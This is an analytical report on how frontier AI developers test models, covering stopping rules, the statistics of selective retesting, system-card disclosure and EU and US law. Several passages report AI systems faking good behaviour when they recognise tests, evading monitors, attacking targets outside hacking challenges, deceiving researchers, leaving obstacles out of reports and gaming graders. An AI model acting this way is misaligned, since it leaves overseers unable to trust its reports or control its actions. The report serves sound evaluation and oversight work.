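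A fixed list of techniques would become outdated in the same way, and staff might try nothing beyond it. Anthropic's $1,000 limit has aged better than a token limit would have, because computing has become cheaper. AISI's attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so $1,000 would pay for about a hundred of them.

These are all arguments against a maximum on elicitation effort. A developer could instead commit to a minimum and a rule for when it may stop after that, which would leave testers free to use a better method if they found one. A company that trains frontier models should be able to afford this. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, although longer simulations and expert red-teaming cost more.

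### Stopping at a plateau

One possible rule is to continue until more effort no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues used a numerical definition of such a plateau, though only to describe their results:

growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

Growth counted as weak if it was below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling of the budget may add no more than about 0.3 points. By this measure, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget. On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, however, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a developer following the rule could not have stopped there with any of them.

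AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when given more tokens. Irregular has proposed looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This falls at first as the budget grows and later rises, and AISI suggests using the low point to avoid overspending. Stopping a safety test there would be risky. If 100 attempts cost $1,000 and 20 succeed, each success costs $50. If doubling the budget brings 25 successes, each costs $80, but the model has still shown more ability, and some attackers would pay the higher price.

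One weakness of plateau rules is that a score can appear level by chance. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, a model makes 355 attempts, and the score counts as level if at most one of them first succeeds in the second half of the budget. If the true growth is 3 points per tenfold increase in budget and the attempts are independent, the score will still appear level about 17 percent of the time. With 12 tasks and 60 attempts, it will appear level 58 percent of the time. A developer that repeatedly checks for a plateau on a small test will soon find one, even if the score is still rising.

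A score can also level off because the set-up limits the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the token limit from 256 to 1,024 increased accuracy from 52 to 93 percent, but raising it to 4,096 added nothing. The second increase lengthened the average answer only from 290 to 293 tokens, so the model hardly used the extra allowance. Limits on time or the number of steps can also make scores level off, as can a model deliberately underperforming. Before stopping, testers should therefore check that the model used the additional budget and try other tools and prompts.

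A minimum is necessary because some scores stay level before they rise. In the 20-hour attack, a test that counted only complete success would have given every model zero at both 5 million and 10 million tokens. Testers following only a plateau rule would have stopped at 10 million, but no model could succeed with fewer than 30 million.

Even with a good stopping rule, testers who can see the score on the final test may be tempted to stop when it is low. METR's (2024) example guidelines largely avoid this by having testers improve their prompts and tools on a separate development set of tasks before measuring the model on the final test. If testers must also continue until scores on the development set plateau, the final score cannot influence when they stop. This works only if the two sets are similar enough for improvements to carry over, and if the developer doesn't return to the development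 set after seeing the final score.

Nobody can test a model with techniques that don't exist yet, so METR (2024) suggested a safety margin to cover the developer's later improvements and the work of outsiders who might steal the model. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also calls for "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but does not specify their size.

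## What developers disclose about failed and repeated tests

Few people outside a company can watch it test a model, so the rest have to judge from published documents whether the developer kept testing until it got the result it wanted. If a system card gives only a final score for each test, readers can't tell whether the developer ran the test once or ten times.

### What the frameworks promise to publish

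Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, and describes them as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. Each report must document the company's evaluations and their results. If Anthropic redacts something from the public version, it must say so, which lets readers ask about what is missing. But this rule doesn't cover an abandoned run that staff leave out of the draft, because nothing has been redacted.

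OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for deciding to deploy. A list of tests would probably satisfy the promise about scope, even without the number of times OpenAI ran each one.

Google DeepMind's clause, in the second version of its framework, is narrower and covers disclosure to governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information, which may include test designs and results, with the appropriate authorities. A model that failed a test and then passed a rerun might not trigger this clause, because the company might no longer believe the model had reached the critical level.

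| Clause | A failed run that a later run replaced | A model the company never releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Covered if "results" means every result | Unclear, since the reports concern deployed models |
| OpenAI's deployment disclosures | Not expressly covered | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind's notices to governments (version 2) | Covered only if the company still thinks the model reached the critical level | Covered on the same condition |

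None of the three clauses separately requires companies to disclose invalid runs or results from earlier checkpoints, so each company decides what to report about them.

### The GPT-6 Astra card against a checklist

The next table shows whether OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, including its later appendices, includes the information a reader would need to spot selective testing. It covers only OpenAI's practice and does not show what Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI publish.

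| Information | What OpenAI provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Attempts per task for several tests | How often OpenAI ran each whole test |
| Error bars | 95 percent intervals for tests against known jailbreaks | Intervals in the written biology results |
| Checkpoints | Mentions of pre-release, near-final and "helpful-only" versions | A list of the versions tested |
| Rule for combining them | The most adverse result, for some biology tests | A general rule |
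| Discarded runs | Counts of "valid" attempts, and two flags that staff overruled | The number of invalid attempts and the reasons |
| Changes to tests | A dated log, with reasons | Some of the old values |

OpenAI reports the number of attempts most clearly for its hacking tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks, and it gets credit for every step it completes in any of five attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges in at least one of four attempts.

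The biology results are less clear. Astra scored 41.36 percent on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. No whole number of correct answers out of 108 gives that score, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts, but it does not say how many.

ProtocolQA was also the only one of four tests for the High level on which Astra stayed below the indicative threshold. Astra scored 45.4 percent, with refusals counted as correct, and the threshold was 54 percent. With 108 questions, that gap is about 1.8 standard errors. This would be enough to limit false passes to 5 percent in a single run, but if a developer could report the best of ten independent runs, the gap would have to be 2.57 standard errors. The result didn't affect Astra's classification, because OpenAI treated it as High on the basis of the other three tests.

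GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model, came much closer to the threshold, scoring 79.2 percent on a 60-question test with an indicative threshold of 80. A model exactly at the threshold would score that low about 44 percent of the time, so a reader who saw only "below threshold" would have learned almost nothing. OpenAI treated this model as High too.

Readers can do such calculations where OpenAI gives counts. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the difference is about 3.8 standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In a second comparison, on 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's flag rate was 0.131 percent, close to the 0.135 percent in the first.

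A result of zero is harder to interpret without a sample size. OpenAI planted honeypots, which are tempting targets outside the assigned task, in a set of very difficult hacking problems. Astra never attacked them. OpenAI's written account does not give the number of attempts, but there were probably at least 400, because another result from the same test is given as 0.2 percent of cases. Zero attacks in 400 attempts is still compatible with a true attack rate of up to 0.7 percent.

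OpenAI reveals little about the attempts it excluded. In September it launched dots, agents that run on Astra and work continuously. It reports no successful attacks on them in 100 "valid" attempts at one test and 2,638 at another. The word "valid" implies that there were also invalid attempts. In two other tests of Astra, the honeypot test and the test of obeying an automatic reviewer, OpenAI's grader flagged one attempt each, and staff judged both flags to be mistakes. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but checking flagged attempts can only lower the failure rate, and OpenAI does not describe a similar check of unflagged ones.

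### Changed tests and corrected scores

OpenAI's change log for the Astra card records when OpenAI changed a result and usually why, but it does not always include the original result. When OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, it put only the new values in the table, so readers cannot see how large the error was. It also removed a plot comparing models on one measure, and gave the reason as "to reduce confusion".

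The five updated alignment tests are a better example, because OpenAI published results from both the old and new versions. With the update, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5 to 7.3 percent on the test of obeying an automatic reviewer, and from 55.4 to 59.6 percent on the honeypot test. Astra had no failures on either version of either test, so readers can tell that the update did not create its favourable score.

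OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), posted on launch day, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. The summary of the current card has the same passage, but with an added sentence that directs readers to the limits of the tests, including signs that Astra recognised when OpenAI was testing it.

Replacing a test that a model has "failed" deserves particular scrutiny, and the Astra card describes a clear case. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model had learned about the flaws it was asked to exploit during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's best score on it was 31.5 percent.

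OpenAI published both scores, when it could have published only the more favourable second one, and still concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. During the new test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, which was some of the strongest evidence of danger.

OpenAI also retired two biology tests it had used for the Critical level. It said it had been working on replacements before it began testing Astra, and it published Astra's results on the old tests a final time. On one, which involved picking out proteins that bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0 percent and its predecessor 7.6 percent. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had guessed the number of correct answers from a variable name containing "single_true". It had therefore looked for faults in a test that gave a favourable result, which developers have less reason to do.

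OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the replacement tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them as it learns more. It published the thresholds together with Astra's scores, so outsiders cannot confirm which came first. However, Astra scored well below most of the thresholds. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

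OpenAI is also considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level, because models now score too high on them for the tests to be informative. Astra exceeded the threshold on both. Without them, it would have exceeded one of two thresholds instead of three of four. The count would have changed even though the model had not, so a developer that retires tests this way should explain how it will interpret the remaining ones.

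### Which snapshot counts

In 2025, Anthropic tested checkpoints, or snapshots, of Claude 4 from different points in training, including helpful-only versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It called this approach conservative because scores from all the checkpoints went into the final assessment. A high score from one checkpoint could therefore count even if the released version scored lower.

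OpenAI did something similar in three of its four current Critical-level biology tests. It ran both the standard Astra and a helpful-only version, and reported in its summary tables whichever result was closer to the threshold. The standard model scored higher on the protein test (0.40 against 0.35), and the helpful-only version scored higher on a test of predicting which animal cells a virus can enter (0.45 against 0.42). Taking the higher score matters because safety training can hide an ability that an attacker could recover.

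Counting refusals as successes has the same purpose, and it can change whether a model reaches a threshold. On the 60-question test, Astra answered 63.3 percent correctly, well below the threshold of 80. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90 percent. This is an upper bound, since Astra would not have got every refused question right, but the unadjusted score would have been a poor measure of how many questions it could answer.

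The choice of rule can matter more for snapshots than for identical runs. Suppose a developer uses the earlier 100-task test, with a dangerous level of 50 percent and an alert threshold of 41.8 percent, on three snapshots. Their true success rates are 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the developer plans to release the last.

| Score that counts | Chance that the developer gets a false pass |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the three | Over 99% |
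| Average of the three | 74% |
| Last snapshot only | 5% |
| Highest of the three | 3% |

Averaging identical runs makes an estimate more accurate, but averaging snapshots mixes the dangerous model's score with those of weaker models. Suppose the snapshot that scores 40 percent is the release version, and it scores below the helpful-only version's 50 percent only because it refuses more often. Testing the release version alone would then give a false pass 64 percent of the time.

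For behaviour tests, by contrast, the developer should judge the version it will release. If an early snapshot lies to its users and further training really fixes this, the early result should not block the final model. The developer should still publish the earlier failures, so that readers know how many versions it tried and what changed between them.

Outside testers often work with a different version of the model. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested a "near-final, representative" Astra over three days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI does not explain how these versions differed from the released model, so if two results conflict, readers cannot tell whether the test or the checkpoint caused the difference.

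### Good behaviour that may be invalid

A run can be invalid even if every tool works. A model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested may not behave well in real use. OpenAI compares such cases to tests whose questions the model saw during training.

OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it misses test awareness that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning.

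*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an outside critique, examines cases in which a model reasoned about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it. On one test, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each stated an intention to fake good behaviour in just under 7 percent of those cases. On the other reported tests, Astra did so more often than Sol. These results are a reason to doubt how much of Astra's better record reflects better values, though the rates depend on what each model puts into words.

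OpenAI also published unfavourable findings from an outside evaluator, AISI, which put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI is unsure how it would act in a real one. These results complicate the perfect scores on OpenAI's own tests, which appear in the same card.

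Anthropic went further in one respect by disclosing that its tests had missed concerning behaviours. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a 24-hour round of alignment tests that Anthropic ran before letting staff use the model as an agent. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Outsiders need information like this to judge how often a company's tests give false reassurance.

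### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The successor was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In late September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had cancelled its release.

OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet safety standards, according to The New York Times, cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,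 cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

The cancellation is good evidence that a failed behaviour test can stop a release at OpenAI, even when the product is nearly ready. The reports describe kinds of misbehaviour but give no failure rates, numbers of attempts or release threshold. OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing did not apply, because the company never deployed the model.

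The card for GPT-6 Astra does not show where the threshold is either. OpenAI released that model although it tried to get around warnings in 19 percent of attempts on one test. It also caused unintended harm in 3.4 percent of simulated office tasks when it had no instructions about asking for confirmation. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably did worse on at least one test, but outsiders cannot tell which or by how much. OpenAI also does not give the pass marks for the alignment tests it requires before wide internal use, or say whether an earlier version failed them.

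Other models in the family followed, and OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers several of the same alignment tests, including those on warnings and honeypots. The shared version number does not prove that Terra and the cancelled Astra came from the same training run, so Terra's results cannot replace the missing ones.

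### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a change log. For each type of dangerous ability, it separates the tests that OpenAI used for its decision from "additional informational assessments". This separation makes it harder to reclassify an unfavourable test as informational later, provided that OpenAI divided the tests before it saw the scores.

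Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the card's safety overview point by point. It includes several unfavourable findings:

- GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement.
- It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.
- It showed more awareness of being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests.
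- It initially resisted jailbreaks less well, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses.

The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers this a step backwards because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, which would make an equal score weaker evidence of safety.

The overview compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but not with GPT-6.1, which the company cancelled. This comparison can show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than a model already in use. To judge whether OpenAI corrected the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, a reader would need the results of both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

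OpenAI also changed at least one deception test around this time. Its September results include "Coding Deception", which measured false or misleading reports about coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, and the GPT-6.2 card replace it with "Blocker Deception". The name suggests a test of whether models admit what got in their way. The GPT-6.2 models did worse at this, so the change does not look like an attempt to get better scores. But if GPT-6.1 Astra failed the old test and GPT-6.2 Astra was given only the new one, their results would not be comparable.

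In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A delay gives a developer time to repair a model and to train and test more candidates.

### Telling a repair from a lucky retest

When a new version of a model passes a test that an earlier version failed, the model may have improved or may have passed by chance. Suppose a developer will release a model if it misbehaves in no more than 2 percent of 500 attempts. The first version has a true misbehavior rate of 3 percent and fails. Further training either lowers the rate to 1 percent or leaves it unchanged, and the two outcomes seem equally likely before the retest.

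| How the developer retests | Chance of passing if repaired | Chance of passing if unchanged | Chance that a model that passes is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new version, tested once | 99% | 11% | 90% |
| Five new versions, releasing any that passes | Over 99% | 46% | 69% |

In the second row, the training works for either all five versions or none. The released model's published score could be the same in both rows, so the number of candidates is part of the evidence. Without that number, a reader might mistake the second case for the first.

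A model that passes a repeated test may have been repaired or lucky, or it may have learned to handle only the situations in the test. Outside and internal testers of dots found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the agents' instructions and repeated "selected scenarios", which the agents then handled well. This confirms that the new instructions work in those scenarios. New scenarios from testers who had not seen the fix would be better evidence that it works elsewhere. OpenAI built several alignment tests for the original Astra only after training had finished, so the model could not have been trained on those exact tests.

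The clearest sign of a repair in GPT-6.2 concerns jailbreaks, because OpenAI disclosed both the problem and what it changed, though Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated. The faults in GPT-6.1 were more general. If OpenAI continued training the same base model, it would need to show that the deception had gone and not just become harder to detect. That is harder to show because GPT-6.2 Astra is more aware of tests, and a model that recognises a test can pass it without having changed its behaviour elsewhere. If OpenAI started from a different base model, it would need to show that the new training avoided the original cause.

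### Further tests that raised the risk finding

After its preliminary finding in August about Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. Meanwhile, its staff ran more tests to determine whether the model had reached the Critical level.

A model reaches that level if it can develop attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general instruction. OpenAI could not tell from automated scores whether Astra could do this, so its experts set the model to work on a real browser and a real operating system. They supervised it but were not allowed to offer ideas.

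In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. This made the result less reliable, and OpenAI could have discarded it as an invalid run. Instead, the experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI described both results in the system card, but had mentioned only the successful attack in its announcement two days earlier. Against the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to gain greater access than it should have had.

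OpenAI also published less alarming evidence. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these findings to argue for a more favourable result, but it gave more weight to its own experts' results, which pointed to greater danger.

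OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. The company could still release a model after a Critical finding, so it had less reason to avoid one.

### Disclosure when scores cannot decide

Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research depended partly on subjective assessments, a problem Anthropic had already noted in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card.

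Readers would learn little from a list of runs when a decision rests on staff estimates of whether a model could replace a junior colleague. They need to know whom the company asked, how many disagreed and whether it asked anyone again. Going back only to those who thought the model was over the threshold would have much the same effect as rerunning a failed test.

Anthropic responded by promising sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it decided about the threshold. A favourable determination for Opus 4.6 therefore did not exempt it from publishing a report, which removed one possible reason to seek such a determination. Anthropic still judged for itself which models were clearly more capable, and it published an external version of the report it had prepared.

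## What European and American law adds

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The European rules cover how developers test their models, while the two American laws focus on what developers publish. None of the three specifies how many times developers must run a test or limits reruns.

### The EU Code of Practice

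The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. Much of the practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

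The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act but can show its compliance in another way. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

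| Subject | Operative words of the Code | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | "appropriate for the systemic risk" | Its size |
| Rigour | "high scientific and technical rigour" | The number of tasks and runs |
| Elicitation | "at least a state-of-the-art level" | The budget, and when to stop |
| Model reports | "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" | Which results are relevant |
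| Records | Evaluations, "including their results and strategies" | How detailed the records are |

### The safety margin

Companies that sign the Code define risk tiers, which resemble capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that takes account of several uncertainties:

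- the model may improve after the tests
- testers may not have drawn out its full ability
- similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past
- safeguards may fail

This is broader than the early voluntary buffers, which mainly allowed for growth between tests. The margin should arguably also cover chance variation in scores, since that is an uncertainty of the assessment too, although the Code does not mention it. A developer that reports its best run would then need a larger margin than one that runs the test once. But the Code has no formula for the margin, so the developer can argue that almost any size is appropriate.

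The developer's framework must describe its criteria for accepting risk, and its report on the model must give details of the margin. The developer has to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Neither deadline requires it to choose the margin before testing starts.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could put these duties into practice. One of its sample tiers covers models that can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The framework applies safety margins "based on uncertainty levels", so a noisier test would need a larger margin.

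A low score can also exempt a model from some requirements. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed, the company can skip independent external evaluation and need not publish a summary of its report. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

Suppose the earlier model scored 50 percent on a 400-question benchmark and the new model's true rate is 53 percent. The new model would have about a 12 percent chance of scoring 50 percent or less in a single run, and about a 33 percent chance of doing so at least once in three independent runs. Under the Code, the comparison must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors, and the company must have no other reason to think the new model is materially riskier. The Code does not specify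 how many times the company may run the benchmarks.

### Rigorous tests and repeated tests

The Code requires results to be as accurate as scientifically possible and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. Developers can demonstrate this by using large enough samples, testing for statistical significance, or re-running evaluations "multiple times under different conditions". Reruns show whether a result holds up only if the developer considers all the results, and choosing the most favourable would be the kind of flaw the rule is meant to exclude. These methods are only examples, so a developer could also run a test once and demonstrate accuracy in some other way.

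When eliciting a model's capabilities, developers must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse it and test it with tools like those it will have in normal use. These requirements give developers a standard outside their own judgement, which most voluntary frameworks lack. The required effort should rise as methods improve. After AISI's findings on larger token budgets, for example, a developer that kept to its old budget would struggle to call its methods state of the art.

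The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers report. The practices it records include two that the Code does not require: flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in some weapons-related tests, counting success in any of five attempts.

Testers must have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They also need enough computing power for reruns, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that might make a model seem less capable than it is.

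Under the Code, a company that determines a risk is unacceptable must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and "conduct another round" of the whole assessment, rather than simply run the test again. This restricts retesting only after the company has made that determination. A single adverse score does not by itself amount to one, so the company could repeat the test several times before deciding. The Code also does not limit the number of rounds.

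### Reports and records

Before releasing a model, a company that follows the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The Office may accept the report up to 15 business days late if the company first provides an interim one. The full report must include all relevant results and explain how the company ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions of the model. This is the provision that most clearly covers failed runs. Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy.

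The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples can show whether a grader was reasonable or a tool was broken, but five are far too few to check a score.

Suppose a developer runs a 100-task test six times, with one attempt per task. If it draws five samples at random from all 600 attempts, at least one will almost certainly come from an earlier run, since the chance that all five come from the last run is about 1 in 8,500. But the AI Office would notice only if the developer labelled the samples by run. If the developer drew all five from the last run, they would reveal nothing about the earlier runs.

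Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after releasing the model. They must also record the key decisions in their risk assessment. An inspector could use these records to work out when and why a company repeated a test.

The public sees much less. Companies publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary need only describe the results at a high level.

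### The AI Office's powers and first actions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers come from the AI Act, so they also apply to companies that have not signed the Code. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

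The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Companies that answer with half-truths risk a fine. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the EU could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

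The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. It had found the documents that the companies voluntarily provided insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The AI Office is not reported to have asked about selective testing, but it could use the same power to ask how often a company ran a test.

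### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the law does not prescribe the thresholds, a safety buffer or a testing method.

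This gives the voluntary provisions some legal force. If a company's framework promises three runs and a decision based on the average, reporting the best run instead would break the law. California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. It could therefore change a rule after a failed run and release the model before disclosing the change.

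Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not specify whether a summary must mention every run. Developers must keep redacted information for five years, but the law has no general rule about keeping test records.

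The duty to publish applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, so it did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled. Developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use to the state, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. If OpenAI assessed such risks from GPT-6.1 Astra, the state should have received a summary, but the public would not see it.

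A failed deception test also would not count as a "critical safety incident" that a company must report, because the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brings it closer to California's law. The two laws have very similar provisions on frameworks, summaries and false statements.

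A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, a phrase that California's text does not include. Penalties are also higher for repeated violations, at up to $3 million each after a first penalty of up to $1 million.

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would improve safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to make developers report their run counts without a new law.

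### Could leaving out failed runs be misleading?

Both American laws prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban mentions omissions or failed runs, so it is open to interpretation whether they cover selective reporting.

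Lawyers distinguish between silence and a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Selective reporting is easier to challenge as a half-truth than as silence. The next table applies this distinction to a developer with five adverse runs and one favourable run.

| What the developer publishes | Is it true? | Would it probably count as misleading? |
|---|---|---|
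| Nothing about the test | There is no statement | Probably not, though its summary of results may be incomplete |
| "The model scored 41 percent in our last run" | Yes | Possibly, because readers don't learn how the earlier runs went |
| "The model scores 41 percent, below our alert threshold" | Only of one run | Probably, because readers will assume the score is typical |
| "The model stayed below the threshold in every run" | No | Yes, it is false |

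The omission would also have to be material. Five adverse results out of six would probably matter to anyone judging the risk, at least if the test was important to the release decision. But both laws exempt a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A team that found a real grading fault in the first five runs would have a good defence. A team that kept testing until it got a low score would find it harder to show that reporting only that score was reasonable.

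Legislators weakened California's ban before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the changes included the good-faith exemption and a lower maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

An earlier version of New York's act expressly prohibited knowing, materially misleading "omissions" in documents produced under the law, according to the National Law Review. The amended ban drops that word. A developer could argue that legislators therefore meant to permit omissions. But legislators may have just copied California's wording, and a statement can still mislead because of what it omits.

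The ban may also discourage disclosure. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that companies can reduce their legal risk by saying less about catastrophic risk. A developer that publishes six detailed results gives a prosecutor more to examine than one that publishes a brief summary. The required summaries limit this problem only if they must include enough detail to show how the developer tested the model.

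### How companies translate the duties

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to address the Californian and European rules. It covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, along with model reports, incident response and outside expertise. Its call for "appropriate safety margins" closely follows the Code's wording. OpenAI's announcement does not mention run counts or retest rules, but it is too general to show whether the framework contains any.

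Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025. Neither Anthropic's current voluntary policy nor the testing chapter of OpenAI's policy sets a number of test runs. California can therefore enforce such a number against either company only if that company's compliance framework sets one.

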